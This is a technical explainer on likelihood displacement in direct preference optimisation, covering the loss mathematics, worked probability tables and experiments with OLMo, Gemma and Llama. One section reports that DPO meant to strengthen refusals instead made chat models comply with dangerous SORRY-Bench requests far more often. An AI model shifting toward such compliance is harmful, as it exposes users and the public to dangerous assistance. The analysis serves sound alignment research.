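# Likelihood displacement in DPO: why pushing down rejected outputs can degrade a model with a small vocabulary

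## How DPO trains a model and what its loss leaves free

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between outputs. A person or another model judges which of two outputs for the same prompt is better, and DPO then makes the better output more probable relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first trains a separate reward model on the comparisons and then trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. DPO applies to any model that generates sequences of symbols, including those that need only a small set of symbols, such as models of musical notation, molecules or chess moves.

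An output can become more probable relative to another while both become less probable. The probability they lose then goes to outputs that nobody compared. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of preferred outputs falls while the training loss also falls. A little arithmetic on the loss shows that this can happen, but explaining why it happens in practice requires looking at the networks and data.

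### Tokens, logits and the probability of an output

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can use. A general text model has tens of thousands of tokens or more, while a model of chess moves or melodies may have a few dozen or a few hundred.

At each step the model takes the tokens so far and computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results, so that token *i* with logit $z_i$ gets

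$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The probabilities are all above zero and add up to one. No token can gain unless others lose.

The probability of a whole output is the product of its next-token probabilities, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. An output of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.36. Because such products become tiny for long outputs, practitioners work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Small changes per token add up quickly in a long output. If the probability of each token in a 100-token output falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the output's log-probability falls by about 11.8, making the output about 130,000 times less likely.

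### The pairs, the reference model and the loss

Preference training usually starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of given example outputs. DPO then trains on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$, a preferred output $y^+$ and a rejected output $y^-$. It also uses a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which DPO starts. In practice this is the SFT model (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). Where Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model available, they made one by fine-tuning on the preferred outputs alone.

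For each pair, DPO computes a margin:

$$m_\theta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to output $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the reference model's probability for the same output. The loss is

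$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\, m_\theta)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs, $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer sets. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in one experiment. At the start the model equals its reference, every margin is zero, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.693.

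The DPO loss comes from reinforcement learning with a penalty, of strength $\beta$, on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference. This divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own outputs. For the best model under this objective, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals the reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, the probability that a judge prefers $y^+$ to the rejected output is $\sigma$ of the reward for $y^+$ minus the reward for the rejected output. The prompt-only term cancels in this difference, and maximising the likelihood of the recorded preferences gives the DPO loss.

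Training follows the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)\,(g^+-g^-)\big].$$

Here $g^+$ is the gradient of the preferred output's log-probability and $g^-$ that of the rejected output's. Their difference pushes the preferred output's probability up and the rejected output's down. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)$ scales each pair's push. It starts at 0.5, approaches 1 for a pair that the model orders wrongly relative to the reference, and falls towards 0 as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could cause the language model to degenerate. The factor falls slowly when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta=0.1$ it is still 0.27 when the margin reaches 10, by which point the ratio of the preferred output's probability to the rejected output's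 has grown by a factor of about 22,000.

### Two models with the same loss

Suppose that for some prompt the reference model gives the preferred output a probability of 0.30, the rejected output 0.30 and all other outputs together 0.40. The table compares these probabilities with two possible results of training, with $\beta=0.1$.

| | Preferred | Rejected | Everything else | Margin | Loss | Weighting factor |
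|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Model A | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | 0.640 | 0.473 |
| Model B | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | 0.640 | 0.473 |

Model A is what a developer would hope for. Model B has nearly stopped producing the preferred output, and 96% of its probability is on outputs that no one judged. Both models make the preferred output three times as likely as the rejected one, and the loss depends only on that ratio. Subtracting ln 15 from both of A's log-probabilities gives B's, and shifting both by the same amount does not change the loss. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this property likelihood underdetermination. The weighting factor does not correct it, because it also depends only on the margin. As the margin grows, the gradient shrinks toward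 zero, and nothing in the loss restores probability that both outputs have lost during training.

In *C-3DPO*, Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) describe the same freedom as one equation with two unknowns. Their example starts from reference probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, with the target of making the preferred output 20 times as likely as the rejected one. The pair 0.4 and 0.02 meets the target, and so does 0.001 and 0.00005. (The paper prints 0.0002 for the last figure, evidently a slip, since that would give a ratio of 5.) Two probabilities with a fixed ratio can rise only until they add up to one, but they can fall arbitrarily close to zero. In the table's example, every pair $3t$ and $t$ has the same loss, from 0.75 and 0.25 down to almost nothing.

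The loss is also more sensitive to changes in the less likely output, because the slope of the logarithm is one over the probability. In model A, the rejected output has probability 0.15 and the preferred one 0.45, so taking a small amount of probability from the rejected output lowers the loss three times as much as giving that amount to the preferred one. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes this point and adds that driving the rejected output's probability to zero minimises the loss whatever probability the preferred output has.

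Accuracy measured on the pairs does not distinguish A from B either. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, study how often a model has raised the preferred output relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference, and show that a low enough DPO loss guarantees a good score on this measure. Both models in the table score perfectly. Wills and colleagues warn that both outputs may have lost probability, and that the preferred one may still be less likely than the rejected one. For example, if the rejected output is ten times as likely as the preferred one under the reference and five times as likely after training, the pair counts as a success. In an experiment in *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) with Pythia-410M, a small open language model, the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected outputs could both drop after the switch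 from SFT to DPO, even as the gap between them widened.

### Why the reference model does not remove the freedom

In the reinforcement learning objective, the KL penalty against the reference model discourages moving probability to other outputs. If "everything else" is treated as a single outcome, the KL divergence from the reference is 0.078 for model A and 0.737 for model B, so the penalty would be more than nine times as large for B. In the DPO loss, however, the reference enters each pair only through the difference between its fixed log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected outputs. This difference sets a starting point for the margin but does not penalize moving probability to other outputs.

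Rafailov and colleagues knew that preferences determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. They argued that this constant is settled because a model's probabilities must add up to one, so it cannot shift the log-probabilities of all its outputs by the same amount. The argument is sound when the comparisons constrain every output, but a finite dataset typically has only two outputs for a prompt, out of an astronomical number. The probabilities of those two can fall together while the rest rise to keep the total at one. Under DPO's formula for reward, model B is the right model for a judge who prefers everything else to either output in the pair, and no comparison in the data contradicts that judge.

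Guo and colleagues trace the lack of control to DPO's use of labelled pairs alone. They rewrite the DPO loss, taken over all possible pairs, as a sum of two parts. The first moves each output's log-probability according to how often judges prefer it to other outputs. The second does not depend on the judgements and penalises any pair whose gap has moved from the reference model's gap. Over all possible pairs, this penalty is zero only if the model equals the reference, so it anchors the model. DPO computes the penalty only on the labelled pairs, where it again depends only on the gap inside each pair.

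*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the standard DPO loss also follows from a second problem, in which the penalty covers only the outputs in the dataset. If some output outside the data has at least as high a reward as those inside it, the best model for this second problem gives every output in the data at most 1/*e*, or about 37%, of its reference probability. Deriving the loss from a KL penalty therefore does not by itself guarantee what model training will produce, though the theorem does not predict that DPO training will reach the solution to this second problem.

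Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, constructed an example with three outputs and a single comparison. The reference model gives each of the two compared outputs a probability of 0.5 and never produces the third. A model that gives 0.1 to the preferred output, 0 to the rejected one and 0.9 to the third still minimises the DPO loss. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty rules this model out. Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on an artificial task with eight prompts and eight outputs, where DPO raised the probability of one output outside the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23.

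The three-output case assumes a judge who never wavers, which pushes the rejected output's probability to zero. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) removes that assumption. Even if rewards are bounded and the model closely matches the true rewards on every output the reference can produce, a slight underestimate on those outputs leaves some probability over. If any of it goes to an output that the reference gives zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite. A softmax never gives exactly zero, so the divergence stays finite for real models. Song and colleagues also prove that DPO performs well when the reference covers every output well enough, but their bound weakens as the largest possible ratio between model and reference probabilities grows, and that ratio can be enormous for long outputs.

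A larger $\beta$ does not solve this problem. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves that, when no output appears in more than one pair and each output has its own parameter, the loss reaches its minimum only as every margin goes to infinity, for any $\beta$ above zero. A larger $\beta$ only makes the push fade sooner as the margin grows. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) had already concluded more generally that with too few constraints, "which is almost always the case", the optimal model is not unique and the KL regularisation fails.

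Measurements of how far DPO models drift from their reference model are mixed. In the original experiments on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO earned more reward than the reinforcement learning methods at every level of KL divergence, so a DPO model can stay close to its reference. Song and colleagues, training on summaries of Reddit posts, measured KL divergences of 44.9 for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 69.0 for one with 2.8 billion. When they added an explicit KL penalty, computed on outputs sampled from the model during training, the divergences fell to 27.1 and 49.0. This drop suggests that the DPO loss does not fully enforce the KL penalty from which it is derived.

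The loss permits model B but does not by itself steer training there. In a model with an independent logit for each of the three outcomes in the table, the DPO gradient would raise the preferred logit, lower the rejected one by the same amount and leave the third alone. By the time the margin reached ln 3, the probabilities would be about 0.48, 0.16 and 0.37, close to model A, and the preferred output's probability would have risen at every step. In a real network, the logits are not independent because the same parameters produce the scores of every token in every context. An update that lowers the rejected output's score therefore also changes the preferred output's score, and sometimes lowers it by more than the update in its favour raises it.

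## What likelihood displacement is and when it does harm

Razin and colleagues define likelihood displacement formally by comparing the model at the start of training, $\theta_{\text{init}}$, with the model at the end, $\theta_{\text{fin}}$. Likelihood displacement has occurred if the loss is lower at the end and

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\pi_{\theta_{\text{fin}}}(y^+\mid x)\;<\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\pi_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(y^+\mid x).$$

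It has occurred for a single pair if that pair's preferred output has a lower log-probability at the end than at the start.

The definition averages log-probabilities, so a few steep falls can outweigh many gains. If the probabilities of nine preferred outputs rise from 0.1 to 0.2 and that of a tenth falls from 0.1 to 0.0001, the average log-probability drops. Long outputs also count for more than short ones, because their log-probabilities are sums over more tokens.

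Whether a fall in likelihood counts as displacement also depends on the starting point. *ACPO* (2026), a paper on models that take both images and text, tracks the implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Under DPO, the implicit reward of preferred outputs rose early in training and then declined to about +2, while that of rejected outputs fell to −25. This isn't displacement by Razin and colleagues' definition, although the paper presents it as such, because a positive value means that the preferred outputs were still more likely than under the reference model.

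The probability of preferred outputs also commonly falls below its starting point, and not only on the training pairs. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that on test data, the log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected outputs are sharply lower after DPO than in the original SFT model. More training does not necessarily reverse the fall. In an experiment by Pipano and colleagues, 99.63% of the preferred outputs that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three.

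Whether displacement does harm depends on which outputs gain probability. Razin and colleagues call it benign if those outputs are about as good as the preferred one, for instance if they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are much worse. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to sample from the trained model and judge its outputs, because a training log with only the preferred and rejected log-probabilities doesn't show which other outputs gained.

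### Ranking errors, over-optimisation and degeneration

Displacement is different from a ranking error, where the rejected output is still more likely than the preferred one after training. Razin and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Angelica Chen and colleagues showing that DPO often leaves such errors uncorrected. Either problem can occur alone. Model B from the earlier table ranks its pair correctly, with the preferred output at 0.03 and the rejected one at 0.01, yet its preferred output has been displaced. If the preferred output rises from 0.02 to 0.04 while the rejected one falls from 0.20 to 0.10, nothing has been displaced but the ranking is still wrong. In Razin and colleagues' own experiments, the preferred output often remained the more likely of the two even as it lost probability.

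Over-optimisation is closer to the opposite problem. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) plots the likelihood of preferred outputs against how often a model's answers beat those of GPT-3.5-Turbo. Neither a higher likelihood nor a wider gap in likelihood between preferred and rejected outputs reliably brought more wins, and the best models did not have the highest values of either. A developer who treats the preferred output's likelihood as a measure of quality may therefore worry about a harmless fall or train too long to raise it.

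Degeneration is a visible fault in what a model generates, such as endless repetition or an invalid string. Displacement is a change in the probabilities of particular training outputs, and even when it is catastrophic, every generated sentence can still be fluent. In experiments with Pythia-410M, *Gradient-Gated DPO* distinguishes three effects: the probabilities of the preferred and rejected outputs fall together, probability concentrates on outputs the model already favoured, and the probabilities of already unlikely outputs fall especially steeply.

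### The first reports

Razin and colleagues coined the term "likelihood displacement", but they credit six earlier papers from 2024 with observing the fall in the preferred output's probability. Pal and colleagues described it in *Smaug* in February. Papers led by Yuan, Pang, Tajwar and Rafailov followed in April, and one led by Zhihan Liu in May. Pal's and Tajwar's groups suspected that the fall happens when the two outputs in a pair are too similar. Tajwar's group also pointed to limited model capacity and interference between training examples, while Rafailov's group attributed the fall to the SFT phase before DPO.

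Razin and colleagues tested these explanations by removing as many of the suspected causes as they could.

### One prompt and one token

Their experiment used 1,000 prompts about whether ends justify means, taken from the Persona dataset. Each prompt contains a statement and asks whether the model would say it. One statement, from Razin and colleagues' slides, is "Doing bad things is sometimes necessary in order to accomplish important goals". Every answer is a single token, such as "Yes", "Sure", "No" or "Never".

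The models were OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. Each first went through one pass of SFT on all 1,000 prompts, with disagreeing or hesitant answers for statements that endorse the trait and agreeing answers for the rest. DPO then trained the model for 100 steps on one randomly chosen prompt with one pair of answers, at $\beta=0.1$. Each setting had ten such runs, each with a different prompt. Runs in which the loss rose at any step were discarded, so that unstable training could not explain the results. At least five runs remained in every setting.

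The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps of a run, averaged over runs. The last column compares the preferred token's probability after 100 steps with its probability before DPO.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall | Other tokens that gained | Preferred token after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of "yes" | Up 0.18 |
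| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" at first, then variants of "no" | Among the top three gainers in one run of eight |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of "yes" | Up 0.71 |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of "no"; "yes" or "Yeah" in a few runs | Up 0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "yes" | Not among the top three gainers |
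| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of "sure"; "Maybe", "No" or "Never" in single runs | Up 0.86 |

The falls in probability range from 0.21 to 0.96. In the most striking case, OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never". After five training steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, and "Yes" was among the three tokens that gained most in each of the eight runs. The model had become much more likely to agree with the statement, even though both answers in the training pair were negative.

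The reversal did not last. By step 25, the token whose probability had risen most in these runs was "no" in lower case with a space before it, up 0.90 on average, and by step 100 variants of "no" held most of the probability. In the other two models, tokens of opposite meaning rose sharply only in scattered runs, also around step 5. The experiment therefore shows that catastrophic displacement can happen with a single pair of one-token answers, but in this setting it was temporary, and the harm would depend on when training stopped.

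The last column also shows that most of these falls came after an initial rise. One light pass of SFT had left many of the preferred tokens with low probability. DPO raised their probability quickly, and they then lost part of the gain. In four of the six settings, the preferred token finished above its starting probability in most or all runs, so a comparison of start and finish would not count those runs as displacement. They still show that an update can lower a preferred token's probability even with no other training example to interfere.

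The results in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) are compatible with those of the Persona runs, though they look different at first. One gradient step on one pair raised the probability of the preferred output, lowered that of the rejected output, and barely changed those of unrelated outputs. Many preferred outputs fell only when the step used a whole batch of pairs, which Kim and colleagues attribute to similarities in meaning between outputs. But they looked at a single step, and most of the preferred tokens in the Persona runs also rose at first. Other training examples can make displacement worse, as Razin and colleagues' theory also predicts, but preferred outputs can fall later in training without them.

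### Training a model to refuse

Developers often want a model to refuse dangerous requests more reliably. A natural approach is to sample answers from the model, mark the refusals as preferred and run DPO. In their second experiment, Razin and colleagues did this with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models that already refused most such requests.

The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should decline. The researchers removed 15 of its 450 base prompts because they lacked suitable human-labelled answers, then used 85% of the rest for training and 15% for testing. Each model generated two answers to each prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred output. Otherwise, a separate reward model picked the better answer.

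The models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of the pairs, both the preferred and the rejected output were refusals. Such a pair is like preferring "No" over "Never", since the rejected output is also the kind of answer the developer wants more of.

After one pass of DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the training prompts, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. Refusals on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. For some prompts, the model had originally produced two refusals but now complied. The trade-off between refusals and helpfulness that is common in safety training cannot explain this result, because nothing in this training rewarded helpfulness.

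The average log-probability of the preferred outputs fell by 59.2 for Gemma and 48.1 for Llama. In a 100-token refusal, a fall of 48.1 would leave the typical token with about 62% of its former probability.

Breaking ties at random instead of with the reward model gave similar results, so the reward model's preferences did not cause the drop in refusals. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on the full set. By contrast, training on human-labelled answers from other models, with one refusal and one non-refusal in every pair, raised the probability of the preferred outputs (by 54.6 for Gemma and 24.9 for Llama) and did not lower the refusal rate.

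The learning rate also differed in that last comparison, which may explain part of the result. For each dataset, the researchers used the largest learning rate at which the loss still ended lower than it began, and this was five times higher for the model-generated pairs than for the human-labelled ones. But the higher learning rate cannot be the whole explanation, because the refusal rate rose when they used it on a small subset of the model-generated pairs, chosen for having dissimilar internal representations.

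The experiment covers two small models and a few hundred prompts, and Razin and colleagues do not claim that the same thing always happens. But it shows that a developer can follow a standard recipe, see the loss fall and still end up with a less safe model.

### Why preferred outputs often have to fall

*From r to Q* (2024), the paper by Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues that blamed the SFT phase, argues that a fall is often what one should expect. Its argument starts from an identity. Draw outputs from the reference model and average how much the log-probability of each has changed:

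$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big).$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two models are identical. The average change is therefore zero at the start, and any training that changes the model, good or bad, makes it negative, so the reference model's typical outputs become less likely on average. This divergence averages over the reference model's outputs, whereas the penalty from which DPO is derived averages over the outputs of the model in training.

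The average in the identity must be negative, but this does not mean that preferred outputs must become less likely. For model A from the earlier table, the average is −0.09, although the preferred output became 50% more likely. For model B, which nearly stopped producing the preferred output, the average is −1.36.

The argument is stronger when the reference model has gone through SFT on the preferred outputs alone, a common practice that the original DPO paper recommends. If SFT fitted the model perfectly, the preferred outputs are typical samples from it, and their average log-probability is already as high as it can go. Any change DPO then makes to the model's output distribution must lower that average.

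Real SFT is less thorough. If $p^+$ is the distribution from which the preferred outputs come, their average change is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^+}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}\big(p^+\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(p^+\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big).$$

If the model already fits the preferred outputs perfectly before DPO, the first term on the right is zero and their log-probability must fall. When the fit is poor, the first term is large, and their log-probability can rise by up to that amount if DPO brings the model closer to them.

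The evidence mostly supports this. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B to summarise Reddit posts. When they ran SFT before DPO, the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected outputs both declined while the gap between them grew. Without SFT, the average showed little trend, and the preferred outputs stayed above their starting point. The human-labelled refusals also fit the pattern. They came from other models, the reference model had not been trained on them, and their probability rose.

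Razin and colleagues object that displacement does not need an SFT phase. They repeated the Persona experiment on models that had skipped SFT and again saw the probability of preferred tokens fall, by 0.10 to 0.99. But these falls, too, were between two steps within a run. After 100 steps, the preferred token was above its starting probability in most or all runs of each of the six settings. In the most extreme setting, Llama-3-8B trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" dropped from 0.99 to almost nothing, and around step 25 a variant of "certain" had gained 0.93. By step 100, "Sure" had recovered completely. These runs show that a temporary fall does not require SFT, but they do not contradict the claim in *From r to Q*, which is about the trained model relative to its reference.

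The KL argument implies that a modest decline in preferred log-probability after SFT on the same outputs is not a sign of a fault, and that an increase may be impossible. A large decline is harder to dismiss because, when the reference model is well fitted, the size of the decline measures how far the model has moved from it.

The argument also doesn't establish where the probability goes. In the refusal experiment, each model had generated both outputs of every pair itself, so some fall in the log-probability of such outputs was expected. The models could have shifted towards firmer or differently worded refusals, but they shifted towards compliance. Rafailov and colleagues warn that DPO after SFT on preferred outputs lowers the likelihood of all the training data in favour of "extrapolated responses", which could lead to over-fitting.

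### Falls that do no harm

The largest fall in the first Persona experiment barely changed the meaning of the answer. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03. After 100 steps, nearly all of the lost probability had moved to lowercase "yes", with or without a leading space. A person reading the answer would hardly notice, but a program that accepts only the exact string "Yes" would reject it.

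In a less trivial case from the refusal experiment, the preferred refusals still lost log-probability when the models were trained on the subset of dissimilar pairs, by 45.7 on average for Gemma and 27.7 for Llama. Gemma's drop was more than three-quarters of its drop on the full dataset, yet the refusal rate went up. The models had shifted probability from the refusals in the data to other refusals. A developer looking only at the preferred log-probability would have had little indication that training on the subset made the model safer while training on the full dataset made it less safe.

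A fall in the preferred output's probability is sometimes desirable. A preference label records only that one output is better than another, and both may be worse than what the model already produces. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) reports that about 80% of the preferred outputs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Training that model to make these outputs more likely could therefore make it worse. The model would do better to learn what separates the two outputs in each pair while becoming less likely to produce either.

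An open-ended request has many good answers, so probability lost by one has a fair chance of shifting to another. This may be part of why DPO has worked well for general instruction following even when it lowers the probability of preferred responses. Razin and colleagues infer from this success that displacement is often benign in such settings.

A mathematics problem has far fewer acceptable outputs for probability to move to. Several of the 2024 papers found that DPO tended to lower scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, and Razin and colleagues regard this as an earlier case of catastrophic displacement. They argue that where only a few outputs are correct, almost any displacement from a correct one is catastrophic. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) gives the same explanation. The benchmark scores alone do not prove it, since DPO changes more about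 a model than the probability of its correct answers.

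## How shared tokens and near-identical outputs are pushed down together

A correct solution to a mathematics problem and an incorrect one can differ by a single digit. Some of the groups that first reported preferred outputs becoming less likely during training suspected that such pairs were the cause. Most of the preferred output's log-probability in these pairs comes from tokens that also occur in the rejected output, so if those tokens become less likely, so does the preferred output. Whether the shared tokens become less likely depends partly on where they appear in the outputs.

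### What cancels and what does not

The log-probability of an output has one term for each token, and so does the margin. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as

$$m_\theta=\sum_t a_t^+-\sum_t a_t^-,\qquad a_t^{\pm}=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t^{\pm}\mid x,\,y_{<t}^{\pm})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t^{\pm}\mid x,\,y_{<t}^{\pm})},$$

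where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$.

Suppose the preferred output is "The total is 12 apples." and the rejected output is "The total is 15 apples." Each word, number and full stop is one token, and each output finishes with an end marker, the token that tells the model to stop. The first three tokens follow the same text in both outputs, so the model gives them the same probabilities. Their terms therefore cancel exactly in the margin and its gradient.

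At the fourth position, the context is still the same but the tokens differ. Raising the logit of token $j$ changes $\log p_i$ at the rate $1-p_j$ if $j=i$ and $-p_j$ otherwise. Subtracting the rates for "15" from those for "12" cancels every $p_j$. This leaves a push of $+1$ on the logit of "12", $-1$ on that of "15" and nothing on any other token, as a developer would want.

From the fifth position on, the two outputs have the same tokens again, but in different contexts. DPO pushes "apples" up after "12" and down after "15", and does the same with the full stop and the end marker. These pushes cancel only if the model treats the two contexts alike.

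The probability of the common prefix can fall even though its terms cancel exactly in the loss. If "total" becomes less likely, the probabilities of both outputs drop by the same factor and the loss doesn't change. Updates driven by later tokens can cause this drop because they change weights that also produce the prefix probabilities.

The gradients make this precise. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the two outputs' log-probabilities. A small DPO step changes the preferred log-probability in proportion to

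$$g^+\cdot(g^+-g^-)=\|g^+\|^2-g^+\cdot g^-.$$

The preferred output loses probability when the inner product of the two gradients exceeds the squared length of the preferred output's gradient. Saini and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement, a term from earlier work by Hui Yuan and colleagues. If $s$ is the part of each gradient that comes from the common prefix, then $g^+=s+u$ and $g^-=s+v$, and the change becomes $(s+u)\cdot(u-v)$. The prefix term $s$ cancels out of the update, $u-v$, but still affects how that update changes the preferred output's probability.

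### The edit-distance argument

In *Smaug*, Pal and colleagues made an early argument about near-identical pairs and proposed DPO-Positive, a loss that penalises falls in the preferred output's probability. The argument uses edit distance, the number of single-token changes needed to turn one output into the other. The simplest case is a pair of outputs of equal length that differ in one token.

Consider a shared token somewhere after the substitution. Let $p^+$ be its probability in the preferred output and $p^-$ its probability in the rejected one. The preferred output pushes the token's logit up by $1-p^+$, and the rejected output pushes it down by $1-p^-$. If both pushes landed on the same logit, the net push would be

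$$(1-p^+)-(1-p^-)=p^--p^+.$$

The net push on a shared token is negative whenever the token is more likely after the preferred text. If its probability is 0.95 after the preferred text and 0.80 after the rejected text, the upward push is 0.05, the downward push is 0.20, and the net push is −0.15. The upward push is weak when the model already predicts the token well, because the token's probability can rise only slightly.

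The argument depends on two assumptions besides the shape of the pair. The first is that the shared token is more likely after the preferred text than after the rejected text, which is plausible because DPO usually follows SFT on good outputs. The second is that the two contexts share the same logits. If the logits were separate, the token's probability would rise in the preferred context and fall only in the rejected one. A neural network lies somewhere between these cases, because it computes different logits for the two contexts from the same weights.

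The size of the effect depends on what follows the edit. "Apples" is about as likely after "12" as after "15", so its two pushes nearly cancel. But if the preferred output contains "7 × 2 = 14" and the rejected one contains "8 × 2 = 14", the model may give "14" a probability of 0.99 in the first and 0.05 in the second, for a net push of −0.94. The tokens most likely to be pushed down are therefore those that the edited token helps to predict. More tokens can be pushed down when the edit comes near the beginning of a long solution than when it comes at the end.

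The first assumption can fail when a model generated the rejected output and a person then corrected one word, because the text after that word may fit the original word better than the correction. In that case $p^-$ exceeds $p^+$ and the net push is upward. Low edit distance alone therefore does not determine whether shared tokens are pushed up or down.

### A model that only counts tokens

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* studies a model simple enough to solve. It is a bag-of-words model, which ignores order and context and draws every token from one distribution. If $c(y)$ lists how often each token occurs in an output of $n$ tokens, and $\theta$ lists the logits, then

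$$\log\pi_\theta(y)=c(y)\cdot\theta-n\log\sum_j e^{\theta_j}.$$

Training starts with all logits at zero and uses one pair of outputs of equal length. The gradient of the margin is then always $\Delta=c(y^+)-c(y^-)$, the difference between the two outputs' token counts, so after any number of steps the logits are $\theta=\tau\Delta$, where $\tau$ grows during training. A token that occurs equally often in both outputs keeps a logit of zero.

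The paper's first proposition about this model concerns an upper bound on the preferred output's probability:

$$\log\tilde\pi_\theta(y^+)=c(y^+)\cdot\theta-n\max_j\theta_j.$$

The bound never rises during training. The second proposition compares the preferred output with $\hat y$, an output of the same length that repeats the token with the largest entry in $\Delta$. The paper states the result for probabilities, but its proof establishes it for log-probabilities:

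$$\log\pi_\theta(y^+)-\log\pi_\theta(\hat y)=\tau k,\qquad k=c(y^+)\cdot\Delta-n\max_j\Delta_j\le 0.$$

The two propositions describe the same quantity, since the bound $\tilde\pi_\theta(y^+)$ equals the ratio of $\pi_\theta(y^+)$ to $\pi_\theta(\hat y)$. In this model, DPO steadily lowers this ratio, so the preferred output becomes less probable relative to a repeated token.

This happens even with a three-letter alphabet when "ab" is preferred to "cb". The count differences are +1 for a, 0 for b and −1 for c, so the logits are $(t,0,-t)$ and the margin is $2t$. The loss column uses $\beta=0.1$.

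| $t$ | Preferred "ab" | Rejected "cb" | Shared token b | "aa" | Bound on "ab" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 1.000 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.163 | 0.022 | 0.245 | 0.443 | 0.368 | 0.598 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.0001 | 0.047 | 0.903 | 0.050 | 0.437 |

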